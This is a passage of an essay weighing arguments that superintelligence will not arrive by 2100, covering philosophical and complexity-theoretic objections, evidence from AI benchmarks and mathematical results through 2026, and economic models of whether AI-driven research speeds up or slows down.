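Gödel's theorem is undisputed, but the premise that people can see that G is true is doubtful. People can see that if the rules are consistent, then G is true, but the computer can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, people would have to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody could check this for a program that contains billions of numbers. People also hold inconsistent beliefs and have blind spots of their own. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everybody else can see that this is true, but Lucas cannot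 say so without contradicting himself.

If Lucas's argument did work, it would show that brains are not ordinary computers, which is what Penrose believes. Chalmers's reply about machines that use the same physics as brains would still apply. The argument also gives little support to H1, because a machine that could not prove one peculiar statement about its own rules might still be a better mathematician than anyone alive.

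### A proof that learning is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a more recent proof. It assumes that thinking is computation and aims to show that nobody can create a human-like mind by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect examples of how people behave in different situations. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation s, in the form of a string of n zeros and ones, with a behaviour b. For each situation, some set of behaviours Bₛ counts as human-like, out of the set B of all possible behaviours. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length K, for which:

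Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, that rate is 1 percent. The term ε(n) is a small margin above chance, which may shrink as the situations get longer, but not too fast. Ingenia only has to find such a program with non-negligible probability. Van Rooij and colleagues set this very low standard on purpose, reasoning that if even this is infeasible, building a real human-like mind must be harder still.

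Their proof compares Ingenia's task with another one, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here somebody receives examples that each have a yes-or-no answer, along with a promise that one of two things is true: either a short, efficient program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara has shown that this is intractable, meaning that the necessary time grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer can keep up. (Like most results of this kind, this one depends on a conjecture that nearly all experts believe but nobody has proved.)

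Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Somebody could run it several times on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, test the resulting programs on fresh examples and keep the best one. If that program clearly beat chance, the first possibility would be true, and otherwise the second. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Because that problem has no fast solution, Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the method cannot exist.

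Van Rooij and Guest infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy", which seems human-like but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* reports that they still held this view in 2026. Van Rooij said that technology companies would not get close to human-level cognition, whatever resources they used.

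Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out a flaw in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They describe a task in which the examples come from human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample quickly. They therefore proved that no fast method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. They haven't proved that human behaviour is one of the sources that are hard to learn from.

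Guerzhoy tested the reasoning by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. The same steps would "prove" that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, though programs have done this since 2012. They would even "prove" that no program can learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. Both tasks are far easier than the hardest tasks of the same general type.

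So the proof supports H1 only if human behaviour has too little pattern for any fast method to find. Guerzhoy thinks human behaviour has a lot of pattern. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people react to have the regular structure of natural images. Some sources are unlearnable, such as a cryptographic function that scrambles its input beyond recovery, but nobody has shown that people behave like one. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable either.

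Existing AI is evidence that much of human behaviour can be learned. Language models continue a text in a human-like way far more often than random guessing would, which is all that Ingenia has to achieve. They do this even with long legal contracts, which are not trivially simple. This counts against van Rooij and colleagues' claim that success is possible in trivially simple situations, where n is small, but cannot carry over to situations of human complexity.

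The proof would be more troubling if it applied to the human brain. Guerzhoy (2026) argues that anyone who believes that brains are physical, and that no physical process can produce human-level language in a feasible time, must accept either that the conjecture behind such proofs is false or that human beings are an exponentially unlikely accident. An observation selection effect could explain the accident, but Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the conjecture.

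Van Rooij and colleagues could avoid this choice by saying that their theorem covers only learning from samples of human behaviour, which is not how evolution produced brains. But then the theorem wouldn't cover brain emulation either, which copies the brain's structure. It also wouldn't cover a machine that learned physics from experiments and was nothing like a person. Such a machine could still satisfy H2, which requires only that it outperform people.

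### What a machine can gain by rewriting itself

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, looked for limits on how much an AI could improve by modifying itself. He treated intelligence as the ability to make predictions with Bayes' rule, and found that an AI could improve this ability by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better prior probabilities, or collecting better data. Accuracy has a maximum, and hardware limits speed. The AI has no intelligent way to choose better priors, because any good reason for changing them would have to come from data. Only data has no obvious limit, and the AI has to get it from the outside world.

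Benthall concluded that an AI is unlikely to cause an intelligence explosion by changing its own software, although he did not consider his argument decisive. He established that thinking cannot replace evidence. To conclude that an AI would gain little by rewriting itself, we also have to assume that it is already close to the limits he described, and no real system is known to be. An exact calculation over many hypotheses takes far too long, so every practical program uses approximations, and better ones could make a large difference. For example, programs that learn chess by playing against themselves go from random moves to superhuman play with no data beyond the rules.

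Benthall's limits apply equally to people, who have become much better at prediction since the Stone Age by building instruments and doing experiments. Machines could do the same, and H2 doesn't require an intelligence explosion anyway.

### Complex systems

In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that the brain is too complex for anyone to model. The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport took their argument apart step by step. As Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, presents it, the main steps are:

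1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do.
4. No mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough.

If all four are true, human-level AI is impossible, and so is superintelligence. Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if its behaviour depends on much more than its last few steps and averaging that behaviour over time loses information. They say conversation is complex in this sense, so no fixed distribution exists from which a program could draw adequate training examples.

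Rapaport accepts the first step for the sake of argument but finds a gap in the fourth. Landgrebe and Smith show at most that known kinds of mathematics fail. They do not prove that people can't invent another kind. The experts on complex systems they cite believe people can understand such systems.

The third step is also doubtful, because an emulation doesn't have to predict what one particular brain will do. A computer model of the atmosphere stops matching the real weather after a couple of weeks, but it still produces realistic storms. Similarly, an emulated physicist might soon have different thoughts from the original and still be a good physicist.

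The argument against H2 depends mostly on the second step, which is probably false. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system from simulating it. Simulating a system means only getting the same results, and those are what most AI researchers want. Landgrebe and Smith set a very high standard for these results. They want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't come close to that, and a self-driving car would be an improvement if it had fewer serious accidents than they do.

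Human intelligence also counts against the argument as a whole. People handle traffic and conversations without predicting either exactly, so intelligence does not require a perfect model of every complex system.

### Walsh's six objections

Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, expected machines to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, although the title of his 2016 essay sometimes leads people to think he believed H1. He doubted only that machines would then increase their intelligence exponentially by improving themselves. He gave six reasons, including limits on intelligence and diminishing returns to research, and Yampolskiy replied to each.

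One reason is that thinking faster is not the same as being more intelligent. Walsh adapted Vinge's point about dogs and wrote that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy answered that nobody has given a dog thousands of years of training, and that an old Intel 286 processor could not recognize live speech but a faster chip can. The chip example shows that speed helps when the method already works. A dog's brain may not have a method that works for chess, so speed would help a machine that had already reached human level much more than one that had not.

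Walsh also saw no reason why the human level should be a tipping point. People might not be intelligent enough to design a machine that could improve itself. Yampolskiy replied that the human level could be special because a person with unlimited time and paper can compute anything that a computer can. But even a cheap laptop can do this if it has unlimited memory, and it isn't intelligent. Walsh has the stronger argument, though it doesn't count against a slow route to superintelligence.

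The objection Yampolskiy found hardest to answer is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving at it. Walsh wrote that speech recognition programs have never improved the deep learning methods behind them; people did. Yampolskiy answered that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at AI research. That is true, but it doesn't explain how anyone would build the first one. H2 requires only the possibility that human researchers keep making the improvements.

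Finally, Walsh pointed out that some problems are so hard that even exponential growth in computing power makes little difference, and that no computer can solve certain others. Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence wouldn't have to solve them, because people can't either. A machine could fail at every one and still greatly exceed human performance.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus less on what AI can do than on what happens when people use it. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but nobody treats as a separate species. They intend the comparison as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

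In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan expects AI's effects to arrive slowly because a technology passes through several stages. He separates the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the innovation that turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor. A test of the model does not show whether the product is useful. In the next stage, diffusion, people adopt the product and later adapt how they work. Factories, for example, took about forty years to reorganize around electric motors.

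Kelly gives another reason to expect slow effects. He rejects what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He agrees that AI could speed up science, but not that it could cure cancer just by thinking about it.

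Most of this is compatible with H2, because these delays come after the invention of superintelligence. If somebody built one in 2070 and society took until 2110 to adapt to it, H2 would still be true. A machine could also be a far better biologist than any human even if it had to wait for cells to grow.

Slow diffusion could support H1 indirectly. Some skills, such as running a hospital, are hard to learn without practice, so machines might acquire them only as fast as people let them do the work. Slow sales would also leave less money for research. These effects could delay superintelligence by decades, but that would push it past 2100 only if it was already due late in the century.

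Narayanan and Kapoor support H1 more directly when they argue that machines have much less room to surpass people in most real tasks than in chess. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about elections is plausible, because much of the uncertainty comes from events that nobody can foresee. If most fields were like that, nothing could greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all areas of thought. But proving theorems, designing drugs and writing software depend much less on luck, so a better thinker has more to gain in those fields.

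Critics have also questioned the word "normal". The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects do not make AI similar to earlier technologies. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* refers to an interview in which Narayanan seems to expect that chief executives will be able to leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. Making those decisions well would require much of the general ability associated with human-level AI. If Narayanan expects such systems in the foreseeable future, he disagrees with believers in H2 mainly about how quickly the world would change, and much less about what machines will be able to do by 2100.

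## What AI progress since 2017 shows

Dubhashi and Lappin wrote in 2017 that nearly all recent progress in AI depended on labelled data, that the systems were narrow, that reinforcement learning was still primitive for complex tasks, and that no system took part in its own improvement. These limitations make a useful test because two sceptics chose them in advance. Overcoming them would not establish H2, since Dubhashi and Lappin never said these were the only ones, but it would remove their main reasons for believing H1.

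### The gaps of 2017

In 2017, a program that recognized animals had usually learned from thousands of photographs that people had labelled one by one. Language models avoid most of this work. During pretraining, a model receives the beginning of a text and predicts the next word, and the text itself contains the right answer. Developers still use human ratings and worked examples later in training, but the models get most of their knowledge from text that nobody labelled.

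AI systems are also much more general than Deep Blue was. A single model can now write software, answer questions about law and chemistry, and prove theorems. But its abilities are very uneven, and it still does a lot of ordinary office work worse than a competent employee.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. By 2017 it had produced programs that could play Atari games and Go, where the score is clear. Developers have since applied it to language models. A "reasoning model" works through a problem at length before answering, and training rewards the attempts that end in a correct answer. (Dubhashi and Lappin had themselves quoted leaders of deep learning who expected major progress from combining learning with complex reasoning.) According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains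 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this training has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. This gap has closed for checkable tasks but is still open for many others.

AI now also helps improve itself, though people remain in charge. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. No AI system yet designs and builds its successor alone.

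Dubhashi and Lappin also wrote that progress in AI had not been exponential "in any meaningful sense" and came in irregular spurts. In 2017 no good method existed for checking this across many kinds of task. METR has since developed a method for software work.

### How long a task AI can finish

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that it completes with a given reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group measures it. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is:

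P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can do, not how long the model works. AI is typically several times faster than people at the tasks it completes. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one of them.

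*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the estimates for four of the models below, and METR (2026) gives those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
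| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days, which is 3.6-fold growth per year. In its January 2026 update, METR estimated shorter doubling times for recent models, at 131 days for those released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Doubling every 89 days is equivalent to 17-fold growth per year.

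This is strong evidence that progress is exponential, at least for these tasks. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola to the data up to March 2025, and an exponential curve fitted much better than either. But the measurements can't show how long the growth will last. A curve that eventually levels off looks exponential at first, and small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off.

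The longest horizons are also very uncertain. In January 2026, METR had 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show its limit. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, its horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, so some of the apparent acceleration comes from the new tasks. The people METR times also know no more about the project than a new employee would, and someone familiar with it would usually be faster. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore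 can't necessarily do what an experienced programmer does in a day.

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks these problems are so serious that we can learn almost nothing from the measurements about whether AI will replace skilled workers. He calls the sample of people small and biased. He also points out that a computer scores every task, that none of the tasks involves dealing with others, and that mistakes are penalized in very few of them. METR acknowledges that the tasks are unrealistic, and has found that models do worse on messier ones. But Witkin goes too far, because the best models now easily do the kind of task that no model could do in 2023. The measurements show very fast progress on tidy software tasks, but they are evidence about other work only to the extent that this progress carries over to it.

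There is some evidence that much of the progress METR measures doesn't carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam looked at data from OpenAI and Google on how their own employees use AI. He found that the tasks AI could finish in real research were far shorter than METR's results would suggest. The length of the tasks AI could finish with 80 percent reliability inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted, though four months is a short period.

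### From exam questions to open problems

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 questions that its makers describe as at the frontier of human knowledge. When Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 56.8 percent without tools and 64.7 percent with tools such as web search. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools.

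These scores are not perfectly comparable. Models with web access might find the answers online, so Anthropic blocked known pages about the exam and used another model to check for copied answers. Safety rules can also lower a score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 scored 53 percent on an independent test, although it refused to answer 9 percent of the questions. That score is still more than six times the best of early 2025.

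High scores on this exam show that a model has broad expert knowledge and can reason with it, but not that it can make discoveries, because somebody already knew the answer to every question. AI's work in mathematics in 2026 is better evidence that models can make discoveries.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls the disproof the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. In July, Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim that functions of a certain kind can always be reversed.

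The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said the second result had not changed his view of what AI can do, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*. A single counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture about all functions of some kind, and machines are good at checking many candidates, but no amount of checking examples can prove that a statement holds in every case.

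Larger results followed in the autumn. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down under the equations for moving fluids. Quanta Magazine explains that mathematicians had sometimes used ungainly forces to make fluids behave strangely, but the prize version requires smooth forces. On 6 October, OpenAI released 706 more results at once.

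On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. The positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In August, Anthropic had described an earlier attempt in which a research version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent.

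The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Nobody could read that much in a day, but volunteers confirmed that it was correct by the following afternoon. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independent programs also checked every step, including two that come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

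In December, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which a research version of Claude had found. When a ball spins, its axis stays in place. The problem asks whether every bounded linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must similarly map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude constructed one that doesn't. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) ran the formal proof through three separate checkers, which all accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the proof deals with Hilbert spaces, and not just the broader class of spaces for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

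These results bear on Deutsch's argument that AI had made no progress towards creativity. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, but that his first impression of the full proof was that it works quite differently. If Keating is right, AI can produce important new ideas in at least one field.

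People still contributed a good deal. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Alpöge chose a promising approach and Claude then made advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also used language models in their work on fluids, which extended ideas of the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. So the results don't yet show that AI can run a mathematical research programme from start to finish. But they were far ahead of expectations. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

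### What AI still does badly

A 50 percent chance of success is too low for most jobs. If β is 1 in the formula above, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent reliability has a horizon of three hours at 80 percent and about seven minutes at 99 percent. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Trying again doesn't always help. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

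Newer models have similar trouble with ordinary computer work. On a test of operating a computer without help, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task, according to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's previous model scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. This is clear progress, but an employee who failed more than a quarter of such tasks would need a lot of supervision.

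The weaknesses are greater when the work can't be checked automatically. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November. They added longer and more open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when they asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

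*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Six leading models attempted tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Epoch's work is research and writing about AI, which should suit these models better than most jobs.

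Models also learn very little on the job, so Bostrom's complaint about the brilliant recruit is still largely correct. Developers have found a partial substitute in note-taking. Digitalic describes an experimental feature that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes when a session becomes too long to take in at once, and later look up requirements, failed attempts and test results in them. Notes can preserve facts, but a year of practice also gives a person skills that are hard to write down.

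AI also lags behind people in physical skill. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, but sorting parts is only one of the thousands of things people do with their hands. This weakness matters least for H2, because Bostrom's definition concerns areas of thought, and a superintelligence could direct people or machines to do the physical work.

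### Can skill stop at what a computer can check?

AI does best on tasks where a program can check the result, such as writing proofs and software. Finding security flaws is another, since a program can test whether an attack works. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. A defender of H1 can therefore accept every result of 2026 and still argue that superhuman skill will stay within such fields. Understanding AI describes a world in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

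Separating this view from the older one that researchers lack essential ideas helps show how much the evidence favours H2. The table gives rough guesses at the probability that someone in 2017 should have assigned to each result happening by the end of 2026. Each probability is conditional on the results in the rows above it, because the results share some causes.

| Result | H2 | H1: missing ideas | H1: checkable fields only |
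|---|---|---|---|
| Models learn from unlabelled data and work in many fields | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| They complete software tasks that take people hours | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| They settle famous open problems in mathematics | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| They are still weak at judgement and open-ended work | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| All of these | 6.5% | 0.3% | 9.7% |

The mathematics has only a 30 percent probability under H2 because H2 allows superintelligence to come as late as 2100, and if it comes that late, nobody should have expected so much by 2026. For the same reason, today's weaknesses are unsurprising under H2. They should be more surprising to someone who expects superintelligence within two or three years.

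With these guesses, the evidence favours H2 over the missing-ideas view by 24 to 1, and the checkable-fields view over H2 by 3 to 2. Someone who in 2017 gave H2 20 percent, the missing-ideas view 70 percent and the checkable-fields view 10 percent should now give them about 53, 8 and 40 percent. If they had given the checkable-fields view only 1 percent in 2017, H2 would now be at about 81 percent. How far the results support H2 therefore depends mainly on how plausible it was beforehand that machine skill would stop at checkable fields.

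Some sceptics had proposed something like the checkable-fields view in advance. Kelly did so in 2017, as did Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 with their predictions about elections and persuasion. It would therefore be unfair to treat the view as an excuse invented after the Riemann hypothesis was settled, though it was hardly the main case for H1 in 2017. Dubhashi and Lappin raised different objections, and the results count heavily against those.

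A plausible reason is that a model can attempt a million proofs and learn from each failure within seconds, while a government that changes its schools may wait twenty years to find out whether it was right. Training on human ratings is faster, but it rewards a model for what people approve of, so it is hard for the model to get far beyond their judgement. If these limits can't be overcome, machines might match good managers, historians and philosophers without ever greatly exceeding them.

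However, the view has to hold until 2100, not just for the next few models. People develop good judgement from a few decades of slow, noisy feedback, so learning this way is possible, and a machine could pool the experience of thousands of copies. Skill in one field can also help in another. METR found that time horizons in several fields outside its main task set grew at similar exponential rates, although some started much lower. If that continues, a field where AI is weak today is only a few years behind. But Naam's figures from inside OpenAI suggest that the gap between tidy tasks and real work is growing, and the two findings can't both describe the long-run trend.

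The clearest evidence against the checkable-fields view would be a model that trained mostly on work a computer can score and became much better than the best people at work that can't be scored automatically. METR's test could be used to look for this. Its staff could receive proposals for new tests from models and leading researchers without being told the source, use the best ones, and see after a year which they had learned the most from. Models would have to win by a wide margin, and in several unrelated fields, because merely matching people is compatible with H1.

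Defenders of the view should also say beforehand which fields they consider checkable. Otherwise they can call a field checkable once AI masters it, and no result would count against them. Election forecasting, for example, is easy to score once the votes are in, but there are few elections to learn from. If AI became far better than people at such forecasts, that would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but would be weaker evidence about history or philosophy. If the models of 2036 are far better than every mathematician at mathematics, but METR's staff still throw away the tests those models design, the case for H1 will be considerably stronger than it is now.

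## Whether AI that improves AI speeds up or slows down

Suppose an AI system needs two years to make itself twice as good at AI research. The improved system works twice as fast, so it needs one year for the next doubling, half a year for the one after that, and so on. The times add up to 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years, so in theory the system doubles its ability infinitely many times within four years. A real system would reach some physical limit first.

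Bostrom used a faster version in *Superintelligence*. In it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months, as summarized in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022).

These scenarios assume that AI does all the research and that later doublings take no more work than the first. People who disagree about an intelligence explosion mostly disagree about what happens if later doublings take more work.

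### When each doubling is harder than the last

Economists have a standard model for research that gets harder over time. For AI research it looks like this:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ / A^β

Here A is AI capability, measured by how efficiently the software uses computing power, E is the research effort per year, and c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly the work gets harder. If β is 1, each doubling of A takes twice as much work as the last. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research. λ is below 1 if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed, for example because some duplicate each other's work. The returns to research are r = λ/β. In the long run, each doubling of effort makes A double r times.

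While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies add staff and equipment. If AI does all of it, E grows along with A, because a program that needs half as much computing power can run as twice as many copies on the same chips. Putting A in place of E gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

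For example, if β is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but the AI doing the work is 2^r times as fast. If r is 1.2, the AI is 2.30 times as fast, so each doubling takes 2/2.30 = 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes one year, infinitely many doublings take about 7.7 years in total. If r is 0.7, the AI is only 1.62 times as fast, so each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last.

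| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) | Twenty doublings (a millionfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 30 years | 273 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

Software can't become more efficient forever, so r must eventually fall below 1. An explosion that starts with r at 1.2 might end after three doublings or after twenty.

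An r below 1 doesn't mean that AI contributes little to its own progress. Suppose companies keep adding chips and staff, so that research effort grows at a rate n without any help from AI. In the long run, capability then grows at the rate g = r × n. Once AI does the research, its own improvement adds to the effort, so g = r × (n + g), and therefore:

g = r × n / (1 − r)

The new rate is 1/(1 − r) times the old rate. With r = 0.7, progress becomes about 3.3 times as fast and stays that fast as long as companies keep adding resources, but there is no explosion. So even a large measured speed-up doesn't prove that r is above 1.

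### Do ideas get harder to find?

Thorstad thinks that discoveries nearly always get harder to make. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish near the surface are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would have the same trouble, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

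He also uses Moore's law as an example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept chips improving at the old rate only by putting far more people and money into research.

These figures are good evidence that β is above zero, which rules out the four-year picture, but they don't show that r is below 1. If chips doubled in capacity every two years for 43 years, they doubled about 21.5 times. Research productivity fell 18-fold over that period, so maintaining the pace took about 18 times as much research effort, or a little over four doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold. This isn't a forecast for AI, because making a chip denser doesn't make it better at designing chips, and each new generation of chips needs new factories. Still,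 ideas can get much harder to find without the difficulty rising fast enough to prevent an explosion.

Thorstad also relies on work by Neil Thompson of MIT and colleagues, who studied fields such as chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. They found that computing power had to grow exponentially to produce linear gains in performance. But a gain that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. On the usual chess scale, for example, every 400 points of advantage multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

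AI measurements have the same problem. Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into a single capabilities index. According to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a five-point gain on this index corresponds to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. A steady rise of 14 points a year on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, with nearly three doublings a year. Neither scale directly measures how much a gain speeds up the next round of research, which is what matters for the loop.

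Chalmers assumed that more intelligent machines are proportionately better at designing their successors. If every generation is 10 percent better than the last, there is no limit to how good they get. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, no generation is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. But this assumption is about the size of each step, and equally large steps could take longer and longer, as they do in the model when r is 0.7.

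Thorstad also warns against assuming that a fast trend will continue. World population grew so quickly for much of the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model predicted it would be infinite by 2026. It is actually a little over 8 billion. This is a fair warning about explosive growth, but steady doubling can also produce very large increases. By Thorstad's own arithmetic, anything that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in twenty years, and 74 years remain until the end of 2100.

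### Estimates for AI software

Researchers at Forethought found that AI software has probably been improving faster in recent years than the number of human researchers has been growing, which would put r above 1. Epoch AI has estimated r for several kinds of software and found it to be above 1 for image recognition but below 1 for the chess program Stockfish.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but, as with Moore's law, doesn't by itself show that r is below 1.

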